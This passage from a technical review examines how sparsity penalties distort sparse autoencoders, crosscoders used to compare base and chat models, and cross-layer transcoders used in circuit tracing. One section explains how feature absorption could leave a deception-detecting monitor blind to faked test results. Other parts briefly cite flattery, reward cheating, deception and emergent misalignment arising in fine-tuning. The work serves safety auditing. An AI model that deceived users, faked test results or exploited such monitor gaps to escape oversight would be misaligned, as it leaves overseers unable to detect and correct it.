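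If the main latent supplies 1 unit of the "starts with S" signal and other latents supply 3, the score is 0.75. A word scores zero if the main latents account for all of the probe's signal. The final score is the average over all words that the probe classifies correctly. The score captures partial absorption and absorption shared among several latents. By default, any other latent with a positive component along the probe counts as absorbing, even if the overlap is slight, so the score isn't comparable with the earlier rate.

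Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 dictionaries of seven designs. On Gemma-2-2B, all six alternatives had less absorption than the plain L1 design, so replacing that design helps. Absorption also fell as L0 rose, but a higher L0 often makes latents harder for people to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise across their tests.

Larger dictionaries showed more absorption, presumably because they have room for more specific latents like the one for "short". In the Matryoshka design, however, absorption rose only slightly with size. This design trains nested dictionaries together, and the smallest must reconstruct the activations on its own. A general latent in the smallest dictionary therefore still has to activate on "short", even if a larger dictionary has a specific latent for it. Matryoshka dictionaries reconstructed activations slightly less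 well than TopK ones, so a researcher who judged them by reconstruction alone would have rejected the design with the least absorption.

### What happens when L0 is too low?

Absorption happens only when one feature implies another, or nearly does. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that ordinary correlations between features are enough to corrupt a dictionary if it is limited to fewer latents than there are active features.

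For example, suppose feature A appears in 30% of inputs without feature B and 60% of inputs with it, and the limit on active latents leaves none for A. The decoder's constant offset can supply 0.3 of A on every input, which is the best guess when B is absent. When B is present, the best guess is 0.6, so the B latent improves the reconstruction by adding another 0.3 of A. This cuts the average squared error on inputs with B from 0.33 to 0.24. If A were rarer in the presence of B, the B latent would gain a negative component of A instead.

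Chanin and Garriga-Alonso observed both effects in a toy dataset with five features, two of them active on average. A BatchTopK dictionary with an L0 of 2 recovered the features exactly. They then started another dictionary at the correct solution, but training it with an L0 of 1.8 moved it away, and four of the latents picked up part of the fifth feature. Negative correlations could be the worse problem in language, where most topics are unrelated. The paper's example is a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of Harry Potter.

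This undermines a standard way of comparing dictionaries. Researchers usually plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the design with the lower error at a given L0. In a larger toy dataset with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso limited dictionaries to an L0 of 5. The trained dictionary, which had mixed-up latents, had an error of 2.73, while a dictionary built from the true features had an error of 4.88, so choosing by reconstruction error would have rejected the correct dictionary. Gated SAEs need half as many latents as L1 SAEs for comparable reconstruction, but that alone is weak evidence that their latents are closer to the model's features.

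*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic features, similarly found that stronger correlations between features improved reconstruction but made latents slightly worse at detecting those features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a diagnostic that needs no labels. They compute the absolute cosine similarity between the directions of every two latents and average the results. Latents that have absorbed pieces of the same features point in more similar directions, so the average should be lowest near the correct L0. In the 50-feature dataset, the minimum was at an L0 of 11, the correct value.

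On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the average rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Latents also performed best at about that L0 in a benchmark of over 100 classification tasks. Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100, and SAEBench's compromise range is also below 200. The diagnostic is better at ruling out low L0 values than at finding the best one, because the curve can be nearly flat over a wide range. It also requires training a dictionary at each candidate L0.

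Setting L0 very high does not solve the problem. The toy dictionaries also mixed features when L0 was above the true value, although many latents remained correct. At an L0 of 750 in Gemma-2-2B, some latents seemed to fire too often while others still fired too rarely. There may be no single best L0, even in principle. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cites work in which the latents' directions were most accurate at one L0 and their firing was most accurate at another.

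The right L0 does not guarantee the right features either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) generated data from 3,200 known features packed into 100 dimensions and gave each dictionary the correct size and L0. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka dictionaries explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. TopK recovered them almost perfectly in one version of the test.

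### Latents that never fire

Some latents, which researchers call dead, stop firing during training and never recover. A dead latent causes no false alarms, but it wastes capacity, and rare features are the most likely to end up without a latent.

*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* attributes dead latents to the geometry of the lasso. For a fixed dictionary, the ideal L1 activations for each input are the solution of a lasso problem, which normally takes many steps to compute. The encoder has to approximate it in one step, using a linear layer followed by a ReLU. If two dictionary directions are almost parallel, the L1 penalty is nearly the same for either, so a tiny change in the input can shift all the weight from one to the other. The encoder can't reproduce such jumps. Some latents end up with a negative input to the ReLU on every example. The ReLU's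 slope is zero there, so training can no longer adjust their encoder weights.

The proposed remedy adds an L2 penalty to a weighted L1 penalty, a combination statisticians call the elastic net. L2 splits weight between similar directions, so the solution changes more smoothly.

| Model | Latents active | Dead, TopK | Dead, elastic net | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, elastic net |
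|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | about 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.680 | 0.632 |
| Pythia-70m | about 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.760 | 0.719 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.505 | 0.199 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 |

TopK has no L1 penalty, yet at least four-fifths of its latents died in the larger model. That figure probably overstates the problem in practice, because TopK dictionaries normally train with an extra loss term that revives dead latents, and the experiment left such terms out for every design. The elastic net also did worse at the lowest L0 on Pythia, reconstructed less accurately throughout, and brought back some shrinkage. It scored 0.876 on a shrinkage measure where higher is better, compared with 0.954 for TopK, in Pythia dictionaries with about 128 active latents.

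In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang (2025) offers a broader explanation of absorption and dead latents that doesn't depend on L1. Tang treats all the main kinds of sparse dictionary as versions of one optimisation problem and attributes both to that problem's many solutions, including false optima where training can get stuck.

### Can a soft penalty improve TopK?

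TopK leaves several problems unsolved, so a penalty might still be useful alongside it. The GPT-2 experiments showed that adding an L1 term can make TopK latents more reproducible across training runs. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) tested two penalties designed to avoid shrinkage.

One penalty applies L1 only to the activations that TopK is about to discard. These don't affect the reconstruction, so ordinary TopK training puts no pressure on them. Penalising them encourages each latent to stay near zero unless it is among the strongest. The other penalty is the L1 norm of the activations divided by their L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). The ratio is 7/5 for activations of 3 and 4, and 1 for activations of 5 and 0, so the penalty favours concentrating activity in fewer latents. Doubling all the activations leaves the ratio unchanged, which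 removes the incentive to shrink them.

The tests covered three image models, two image collections and three values of k. Jacquier and colleagues scored each latent by the similarity among the images that activated it. The penalty on discarded activations raised the average score in all 18 combinations, in one case from 0.189 to 0.290, with almost no change in reconstruction. The ratio penalty usually gave smaller gains.

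Both penalties skip any latent that TopK never selected in the current batch. Without that exemption, nothing counteracts the penalty on unused latents, and in one comparison the number of dead latents rose from 40 to 2,514 out of 8,192. Applying L1 to all the activations, including those that TopK kept, damaged reconstruction much more quickly as λ increased.

These results show that TopK and soft penalties can work together, but not that the combination reduces absorption. The similarity score is higher when a latent fires only on images that resemble each other, so a latent for dogs that never fired on poodles could still score very well. The experiments used image models, so the effect on language models is still untested.

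### A detector with arbitrary gaps

Suppose a dictionary has one latent for deception and another for faking test results. Faking test results is a kind of deception, so the specific latent could absorb the general one, as "short" absorbed "starts with S". A monitor that used only the deception latent would then miss faked tests. Its developers might not notice, because the texts on which the latent fired most strongly would all involve deception, and those texts can't be used to measure its recall.

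Lowering the alarm threshold and refitting the magnitudes both work for shrinkage, but neither works here. A lower threshold doesn't help when the activation is exactly zero. A refit doesn't change which latents are selected, and the reconstruction may already be perfect. Overall reconstruction scores are also too coarse to reveal the gap. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) point out in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* that a score of 0.99 is compatible with 5% of latents behaving incorrectly.

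A safety team can test for gaps by measuring recall on labelled examples of many different kinds of deception. It can also train a classifier on several latents together, since absorption moves the information to other latents without destroying it. But both methods need labels, and a team with good labels could train a linear probe directly. The measured absorption rates come from spelling tasks, where labels are easy to get, and they don't show how often a latent for deception would fail.

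Low L0 causes a different problem for interventions. If a latent mixes several correlated features, strengthening it pushes the model towards all of them, and away from any features that the latent contains with a negative sign. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this explains some of the disappointing results from steering with sparse autoencoders, but they did not test it.

### The case for keeping a sparsity preference

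Dropping the sparsity requirement might avoid these errors, but it would leave no basis for choosing among the many equally accurate decompositions that Zhao describes.

Sparsity can make an activation's representation unique. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the classical condition, which depends on the dictionary's spark. The spark is the smallest number of directions in the dictionary that are linearly dependent, meaning that they sum to zero under some set of nonzero weights. If the spark is greater than 2m, no activation has two different representations that each use at most m latents, because subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2m directions that sums to zero, which the condition rules out.

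However, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that researchers don't know whether trained dictionaries meet such conditions. Some probably don't. In the TopK dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine similarity of the most similar pair of latents rounded to 1.000. Two exactly parallel directions would give a spark of 2, which is too low to guarantee uniqueness even with one active latent.

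The condition also concerns the activations for a given dictionary, but absorption is an error in the dictionary itself. The directions "starts with S" and "short" are linearly independent, and so are "starts with S" and the sum of those two directions. Each pair gives unique activations for every word, and sparsity selects the second pair. A sparsity preference is therefore a reasonable way to get a definite decomposition, but that decomposition can still be wrong.

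Some recent methods keep the preference for sparsity and try to counteract its side effects. Matryoshka dictionaries do this through their nested structure. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) instead disrupts co-occurrence patterns in the training text, which gives a dictionary fewer chances to merge features that usually appear together. This reduced absorption in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B.

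## Did the L1 penalty create false differences between base and chat models?

Researchers also train sparse dictionaries on two models at once to see how the models differ. An L1 penalty can distort the results more here than in a single-model dictionary, because it can make a concept that is only weaker in one model look absent from it.

The two models are usually a base model, trained only to predict text, and the chat model that developers make from it by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training, on far less data, that teaches the model to follow instructions, hold a conversation and refuse some requests. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, liken comparing the two models to software review, in which engineers read the changes since the last version instead of the whole program. They note that many theoretical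 arguments about AI risk concern fine-tuned models, especially those trained by reinforcement learning. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, cite flattery of users, cheating on rewards and deception as examples of behaviour that emerges during fine-tuning. If fine-tuning changes only a small part of the model, a list of the changes should be much shorter than a full description of the model, and an auditor could search the list for anything alarming.

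### How a crosscoder compares two models

Lindsey and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, introduced the crosscoder for this purpose. It is a sparse autoencoder that reads the activations of both models on the same text. Each latent j has a single activation fⱼ, but it has one direction for the base model and another for the chat model:

base reconstruction = Σ fⱼ · base directionⱼ + offset

chat reconstruction = Σ fⱼ · chat directionⱼ + offset

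The loss adds the squared errors of the two reconstructions to an L1 penalty, which multiplies each activation by the sum of the lengths (norms) of the latent's two directions:

penalty = λ Σ fⱼ × (‖base directionⱼ‖ + ‖chat directionⱼ‖)

If a concept exists only in the chat model, a base direction can't help to reconstruct anything, so training should shrink it to zero. Lindsey and colleagues read the result in the other direction as well, and took a base direction of length zero as a sign that the concept was new to the chat model. They compared the lengths with a score:

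score = ½ × (1 + (chat length − base length) / the larger of the two)

The score is 1 when the base direction has zero length, 0 when the chat direction has zero length, and 0.5 when the two are equally long. Later work classifies latents as chat-only if they score at least 0.9, shared if they score between 0.4 and 0.6, and base-only if they score at most 0.1. A chat-only latent can therefore still have a base direction up to a fifth as long as its chat direction.

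Adding the two lengths was a deliberate choice. An alternative is to treat both directions as one long vector and penalise its length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths. With lengths of 1 and 0.2, the sum is 1.2 and the combined length is about 1.02. Deleting the shorter direction would reduce the sum by 0.2 but the combined length by only about 0.02. Penalising the sum therefore favours latents that belong to one model much more strongly. Lindsey and colleagues found that penalising the combined length gave a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, and suggested using it where model-specific features don't matter.

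Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents' scores formed three obvious clusters. Between four and five thousand latents were specific to each model, and nearly all the rest were shared. Some of the model-specific latents were easy to understand, but most were not. They described their results as very preliminary.

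### Complete shrinkage

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identified two ways the L1 penalty could produce a chat-only latent for a concept that both models have. The paper calls the first "complete shrinkage".

Suppose that a latent's activation is 1 and that the concept contributes 0.2 to the base model's activations. If b is the length of the base direction, the part of the loss that depends on b is

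(0.2 − b)² + λb

Soft thresholding subtracts λ/2, as it does in a dictionary for one model, so the minimum is at b = 0.2 − λ/2. Once λ reaches 0.4, b is zero and the concept appears to be missing from the base model in the crosscoder. If the same concept contributes 1 to the chat model, the chat direction still has length 0.8 when λ is 0.4.

The penalty can also distort the scores of stronger concepts. If a concept contributes 0.5 in the base model and 1 in the chat model, its true score is 0.75, which falls between the shared and chat-only groups. At λ = 0.8, the penalty shortens the directions to 0.1 and 0.6, and the score rises to 0.92. At λ = 1, the base direction disappears. Because L1 subtracts the same amount from both lengths, it moves a moderate difference in strength towards the extreme end of the scale, which makes the groups look more distinct than they are.

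If a latent for deceiving users wrongly appears to be chat-only, an auditor could blame the fine-tuning data. But filtering that data might not remove the concept if the base model already represented it at half strength.

### Latent decoupling

The second artefact, latent decoupling, arises because the penalty is the same for one shared latent as for a pair of model-specific ones. If a concept has an activation of 3 and directions of length 1 in both models, the penalty for a shared latent is 3 × (1 + 1) = 6, before multiplying by λ. For a base-only latent and a chat-only latent, each with an activation of 3, it is 3 × (1 + 0) + 3 × (0 + 1) = 6. The reconstructions are identical too, so the loss is the same.

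The tie becomes more likely to break the wrong way when the two models use a concept in different but overlapping contexts. An ideal crosscoder would have three latents: one for contexts where both models use the concept, and one for each model's own contexts. A crosscoder can instead use two latents, one that covers all the chat model's uses and one that covers all the base model's. With activations and lengths of 1, the costs are:

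| Context | L1 cost, three latents | L1 cost, two latents | Latents active, three latents | Latents active, two latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models use the concept | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Only the chat model uses it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the base model uses it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The L1 penalty is the same for the two-latent and three-latent solutions, but the two-latent solution needs one fewer dictionary entry, which leaves room for another concept. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents, so it favours the three-latent solution in contexts that the models share. It also doesn't penalise the length of a direction, so nothing in its loss directly causes complete shrinkage.

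### Measuring a concept that the crosscoder set to zero

An ordinary refit can't detect either artefact, because a direction that the penalty has set to zero stays at zero. To get round this, Minder and colleagues adapted Wright and Sharkey's method of rescaling latents after training. Their version, latent scaling, uses the latent's chat direction as a stand-in for the missing base direction. For each latent it finds the multiplier β that minimises

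Σ ‖β × activation × chat direction − base model's activations‖²

with no penalty, where the sum runs over many inputs. They compute a second β for the chat model's activations and divide the first by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the latent explains little in the base model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is about equally present in both.

Suppose a latent fires on 100 inputs. Its concept is present in the chat model on all 100, and in the base model at the same strength but on only 60. If no other concepts interfere, the multiplier is 1 for the chat model and 0.6 for the base model, so the ratio is 0.6. The ratio would also be 0.6 if the base model used the concept on all 100 inputs at 60% of the strength.

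To tell the artefacts apart, Minder and colleagues split each model's activations into the crosscoder's reconstruction and the remaining error, and calculated a ratio for each:

- The error ratio detects complete shrinkage. If the penalty deleted a useful base direction, the concept should still be in the part of the base activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct.
- The reconstruction ratio detects latent decoupling. If other latents represent the concept in the base model, it should be in the base reconstruction.

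A chat-only latent counted as truly chat-specific if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio was below 0.5. The second threshold is looser because even a truly chat-specific latent usually overlaps a little with other latents.

Latent scaling can also be wrong, because it assumes that a concept has roughly the same direction in both models. Lindsey and colleagues found that this held for almost all their shared latents, but for a few thousand, the two directions were weakly or even negatively correlated. A concept like that could get a low ratio and be classified as chat-specific even though the base model has it too.

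### How many chat-only latents were false?

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using activations from layer 13 of 26. Each had 73,728 latents, of which about 100 fired at a time, so the comparison was at equal L0. An earlier version of the work, Minder and Dumas (2025), in *Robustly Identifying Concepts Introduced During Chat Fine-Tuning Using Crosscoders*, gives the number of latents in each group:

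| Group | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |

Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder failed the two-part test. Only about one in eight can have passed the test for complete shrinkage, even before the test for decoupling is applied, because the latent with the 404th-lowest error ratio was already at 0.197, just under the threshold. Error ratios went up to about 0.5. About 18% of the chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios within the middle 95% of the range for shared latents. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, most of the 134 chat-only latents passed both tests, with error ratios close to zero and reconstruction ratios that didn't overlap with those of the shared latents.

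The BatchTopK crosscoder also contained more genuine chat-specific latents, though many scored below the chat-only cut-off. It had 301 latents that qualified at a strict threshold of 0.2, compared with 13 in the L1 crosscoder.

The L1 crosscoder gave further evidence of decoupling. It had 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. Some pairs often fired together, as expected if the crosscoder had split one shared concept in two. But about 60% fired mainly in different contexts. Some of those pairs may reflect a real change, where fine-tuning changed when the model uses a concept but not the concept's direction.

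The same bias appeared, with even higher error ratios, in an L1 crosscoder with 16,384 latents that another group had trained on the same models. Minder and colleagues then repeated the comparison on two Llama chat models and on two models with narrower fine-tuning, one on medical text and one by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. For these four models, they used a simpler test that counted a latent as false if its scaling ratio was above 0.6.

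| Fine-tuned model | L1: false / labelled new | BatchTopK: false / labelled new |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 2,132 / 3,176 (67%) | 1 / 134 (1%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 1,210 / 2,442 (50%) | 13 / 97 (13%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,071 / 1,844 (58%) | 2 / 17 (12%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 235 / 246 (96%) | 0 / 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 58 / 59 (98%) | 0 / 0 |

The L1 crosscoder did worst on the narrow fine-tunes, where there was presumably less to find. An auditor using it to see what reinforcement learning had added to the Qwen model would have received a list of 59 concepts, 58 of them falsely labeled as new. The two zeros for BatchTopK are harder to interpret, because a crosscoder that labels nothing as new can't produce false positives.

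### Did the labels predict behaviour?

Latent scaling is itself a fit, so Minder and colleagues also tested whether the labels predicted anything about the models' behaviour. They took the base model's activations, replaced the base version of chosen latents with the chat version, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own. Replacing latents that represent what fine-tuning changed should reduce this divergence.

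Across 512 conversations, Minder and Dumas measured a divergence of 0.282 over whole responses and 1.047 over nine tokens at the start, where base and chat models differ most, without replacing any latents. Replacing all the latents reduced the divergence by 59% over whole responses and 78% at the start, and the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did almost equally well.

They then took the 3,176 latents with the highest scores in each crosscoder and compared the top half with the bottom half. Their divergences give these reductions in the gap:

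| | Whole response, top half | Whole response, bottom half | Start, top half | Start, bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 15% | 14% | 29% | 41% |
| BatchTopK | 18% | 5% | 50% | 6% |

In the BatchTopK crosscoder, latents with higher scores had a much larger effect than those with lower scores. In the L1 crosscoder, the score made no difference over whole responses, and at the start of a response the latents that looked less chat-specific had the larger effect. When Minder and colleagues ranked the same L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half did nearly as well as BatchTopK's top half.

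The L1 crosscoder had therefore captured about as much of the behavioural difference as the BatchTopK one, but the lengths of its directions were a poor indicator of which latents were responsible for that difference. A researcher who already has an L1 crosscoder can use latent scaling to find those latents without training a new crosscoder.

### What the correction changed

After the correction, Minder and colleagues concluded that the clean split into base-only, shared and chat-only latents was an artefact of the loss. A length of zero in an L1 crosscoder doesn't show that a concept is missing from the base model. They concentrated on the chat-only group, so it is less clear how many of the 1,437 base-only latents were artefacts, but the BatchTopK crosscoder had only 5 base-only latents, which suggests that fine-tuning erased very few concepts.

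The Gemma experiments did not include Claude 3 Sonnet, and we cannot infer from them how many of its four to five thousand chat-specific latents were false. The artefacts may explain why so many of those latents were hard to understand. In Gemma's L1 crosscoder, the chat-only latents most affected by the two artefacts had much lower automated interpretability scores than the least affected ones, which were about as interpretable as those in the BatchTopK crosscoder. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Anthropic's follow-up by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, also found that latents exclusive to one model tended to fire often and to mix several unrelated meanings.

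The evidence still supported the idea that fine-tuning produces some distinctive concepts. Several of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents were related to refusal. One fired on requests for harmful instructions, such as how to build a bomb. Another fired on stereotypes about groups of people but not on the bomb request. A third fired when a user stated something false, with an activation of 48 for the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and zero for the claim that it is in Paris. When Dumas and colleagues strengthened refusal latents while the model answered a question about making cheese, the model refused and gave different reasons depending on the latent.

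These latents could still represent old concepts that the chat model uses in new situations. A crosscoder cannot distinguish such concepts from ones learned during fine-tuning, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge. Calling a latent "chat-specific" describes when and how strongly its direction is active in the two models, which is a weaker claim than saying where the concept came from.

### Does BatchTopK hide real differences?

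Replacing L1 with BatchTopK removes most of the false differences but introduces a bias toward shared latents. Suppose a shared latent would reduce the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model, and a chat-specific one would reduce it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. Training favours the shared latent because it reduces the total error by 1.2, even though the chat-specific one reduces the chat model's error more. Dumas and colleagues point out that a model-specific latent must be disproportionately useful to be learned, which favours latents that fire often and may leave out subtler changes.

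Minder and colleagues tried to remove this preference for shared latents by choosing the top latents separately for each model. The crosscoder then produced more chat-only latents, but decoupling also increased, and the number of truly chat-specific latents did not rise. The preference apparently helps keep out false chat-only latents, which is a reason to tolerate it when false alarms are harmful.

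Dumas and colleagues had more success when they subtracted the base model's activations from the chat model's and trained a BatchTopK SAE on the difference, so that it would not use latents on content the two models share. Its reconstruction closed 88% of the behavioural gap, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. The part that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct also closed 60% when they tested it alone, so the crosscoder was missing a lot of relevant information. The difference SAE still closed 82% when they cut it to 2,304 latents.

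*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses the BatchTopK sparsity rule throughout and tries to correct its bias toward shared latents. It compares a standard crosscoder with one that has latents dedicated to a single model, and extends the method to models from different families, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tests how often crosscoders miss a known change, using ten models fine-tuned to have a specific, narrow behaviour. A method succeeded on a model only if it found a latent whose strongest activations matched the behaviour and which could produce the behaviour through steering. A BatchTopK crosscoder with k = 200 succeeded on five of the ten models. With k = 400, which allows more active latents, it succeeded on four. Both versions found the relevant latents in three Qwen models with emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow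 set of bad examples causes much broader bad behaviour.

The Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten. It reserves some latents for concepts that the models don't share and trains them on the difference between the two models' activations, though the test doesn't show how much each change contributed. The test does show that a BatchTopK crosscoder can miss half of a set of planted behaviours, so the empty lists for the medical and reasoning models are weak evidence that fine-tuning added nothing to them.

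## Do sparsity penalties make circuit tracing skip steps?

Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders describe what a model's activations contain, but researchers also want to know how the model gets from one set of activations to the next. A model could answer "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?" in two steps, by recalling Texas and then Austin, or it could have memorised the answer as a single fact. Researchers use circuit tracing to try to distinguish these cases by following the latents that lead from a prompt to an answer. One of the main tools for circuit tracing has a sparsity penalty that can be lower when the tool leaves out an intermediate step.

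### Modelling a computation

In each layer of a language model, attention moves information between tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. Both add their output to the residual stream, a running total that later layers take as input.

SAEs are a poor tool for tracing circuits through an MLP. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an SAE latent typically combines a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the resulting circuits are often too large to use. They proposed the transcoder, a wider and sparser MLP trained to predict the original MLP's output from its input. Researchers can then trace circuits through the transcoder's latents instead of the original neurons.

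Transcoders also seem better than SAEs at finding a layer's real components. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories and forced its neurons to fire sparsely, so the researchers knew which units a good method should recover. A transcoder's learned directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true output directions, compared with 0.465 for an SAE of the same size and sparsity.

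But a transcoder can be wrong in a way that an SAE can't. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that an SAE only describes what the activations contain, so any understandable set of latents that explains them is valid. (This is a little generous, given the gaps that absorption leaves.) A transcoder is also meant to describe how the MLP computes its output, but it can produce the right output by a different method, just as two sorting algorithms can produce the same list. A replacement is mechanistically faithful if it uses the same mechanism as the original, which is separate from whether a model's written reasoning is faithful.

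### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

In a per-layer transcoder, each latent writes only to the output of the layer where it reads. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced a method based on cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), whose latents can also write to every later layer. If a_ℓ is the list of latent activations at layer ℓ, the CLT's prediction for the MLP output at layer m is

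ŷ_m = Σ W_dec(ℓ→m) a_ℓ, summed over all layers ℓ up to m

The extra decoders are useful because models often carry the same concept through many layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen latents, while the CLT needed only latents in layer 1. In one example about capitals, the average path from prompt to answer had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Shorter paths are easier to read, and a missing latent is less likely to break them.

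Ameisen and colleagues use the CLT to draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. They replace the MLPs with the CLT, freeze the attention patterns at their values from the original model, and add the CLT's reconstruction error back at each layer as a constant. The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the errors and the likely next tokens. An edge from one latent to another is the first latent's activation multiplied by the weight connecting it to the second. Since everything else is frozen, a latent's incoming edges add up to its total input. The researchers then prune the graph to the nodes and edges that influence the answer most.

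The substitute model reproduces the original model's activations exactly once the cross-layer transcoder's (CLT's) errors are added back. This is no evidence of faithfulness, because the same correction would make even a very bad CLT match. Without the correction, the largest CLT for an 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original about half the time.

### Why is an extra decoder so cheap?

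The CLT's loss adds a sparsity penalty to the reconstruction error:

penalty = λ Σ tanh(c × ‖Wᵢ‖ × aᵢ)

Here aᵢ is a latent's activation, c is a constant, and Wᵢ is all of that latent's decoders joined into one vector. If a latent has two decoders of length 1, Wᵢ has length √2, or about 1.41.

Suppose a latent has an activation of 1 and a decoder of length 1 for its own layer, and a later layer needs a contribution of length 1 as well. The CLT can give the active latent a second decoder, or it can activate a new latent in the later layer. The table leaves out λ and sets c to 1:

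| Penalty | One latent, one decoder | One latent, two decoders | Two latents, one decoder each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined length, without tanh | 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Joined length, with tanh | 0.76 | 0.89 | 1.52 |
| Number of active latents (L0 or TopK) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With the tanh penalty, a latent's second decoder adds about a sixth as much penalty as a new latent would. Under L0 or TopK, the second decoder isn't penalised at all. Crosscoders add up the lengths of a latent's decoder vectors, which favours latents that belong to one model. Joining the vectors and penalising the length of the result favours latents that write to many places.

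This is harmless when several layers strengthen the same concept, but it is a problem when a later layer computes something new from an earlier result, because the CLT may be able to predict the new quantity directly from the early layer. That usually requires more specialised early latents, one for each relevant combination of inputs, but a large dictionary has room for them.

### A two-step circuit becomes a lookup table

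Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, tested this on a tiny network whose weights they set by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, one of e and f is 1 and the other is 0. If they are equal, both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron:

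i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

The sum e + f + g + h reaches 2 only when both XORs are true, so i is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise.

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reconstructed both layers perfectly even though no second-layer latent fired. It used only eight latents, all in the first layer. Four corresponded to the four input combinations that make the answer true, and wrote the intermediate values and the answer together. The other four detected that one of the XORs was false and cancelled the matching intermediate values. The CLT had learned a lookup table that goes straight from the inputs to the answer.

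Per-layer transcoders also reconstructed the network perfectly, but their second-layer latents took e, f, g and h as inputs and fired only when the answer was true, as the real neuron does.

Sparsity favours the table because a table can have fewer active units than the real network. An average of one first-layer neuron fires per input in the real network, and the second-layer neuron fires on a quarter of inputs, for an average total of 1.25. Twelve of the 16 inputs make at least one neuron fire, so a table with one latent for each of those twelve would average only 0.75 active latents. The trained CLT learned a less sparse table, with about two latents active on average. The toy experiment therefore shows that training can end in a shortcut, but not that it finds the sparsest one.

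The two accounts predict different results if someone intervenes on the network. When a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, the values of e, g and i are all 1. If a researcher sets e to zero before the second layer reads it, the real network's answer falls to 0. In the CLT, the answer stays at 1 because the first-layer latents have already written it.

### Is there skipping in real models?

Nobody knows the true circuits of a real language model in this detail, so the evidence for real models is indirect. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small under matched conditions, with 10,000 latents per layer. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. The per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers, so the imbalance doesn't come from the activations.

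They also measured which layers' latents contributed to the top prediction in attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, using several dozen prompts. With per-layer transcoders, the cumulative contribution rose roughly linearly from the first layer to the last. With a CLT, nearly all of it came from the first two layers. This comparison is less controlled than the one on GPT-2 because it used public transcoders from two different groups.

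A CLT that skips steps would produce both patterns, but so would one that works as intended, merging repeated latents into a single early one. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that a concept that persists from layer 0 to layer 10 can look identical to a shortcut that skips the layers in between.

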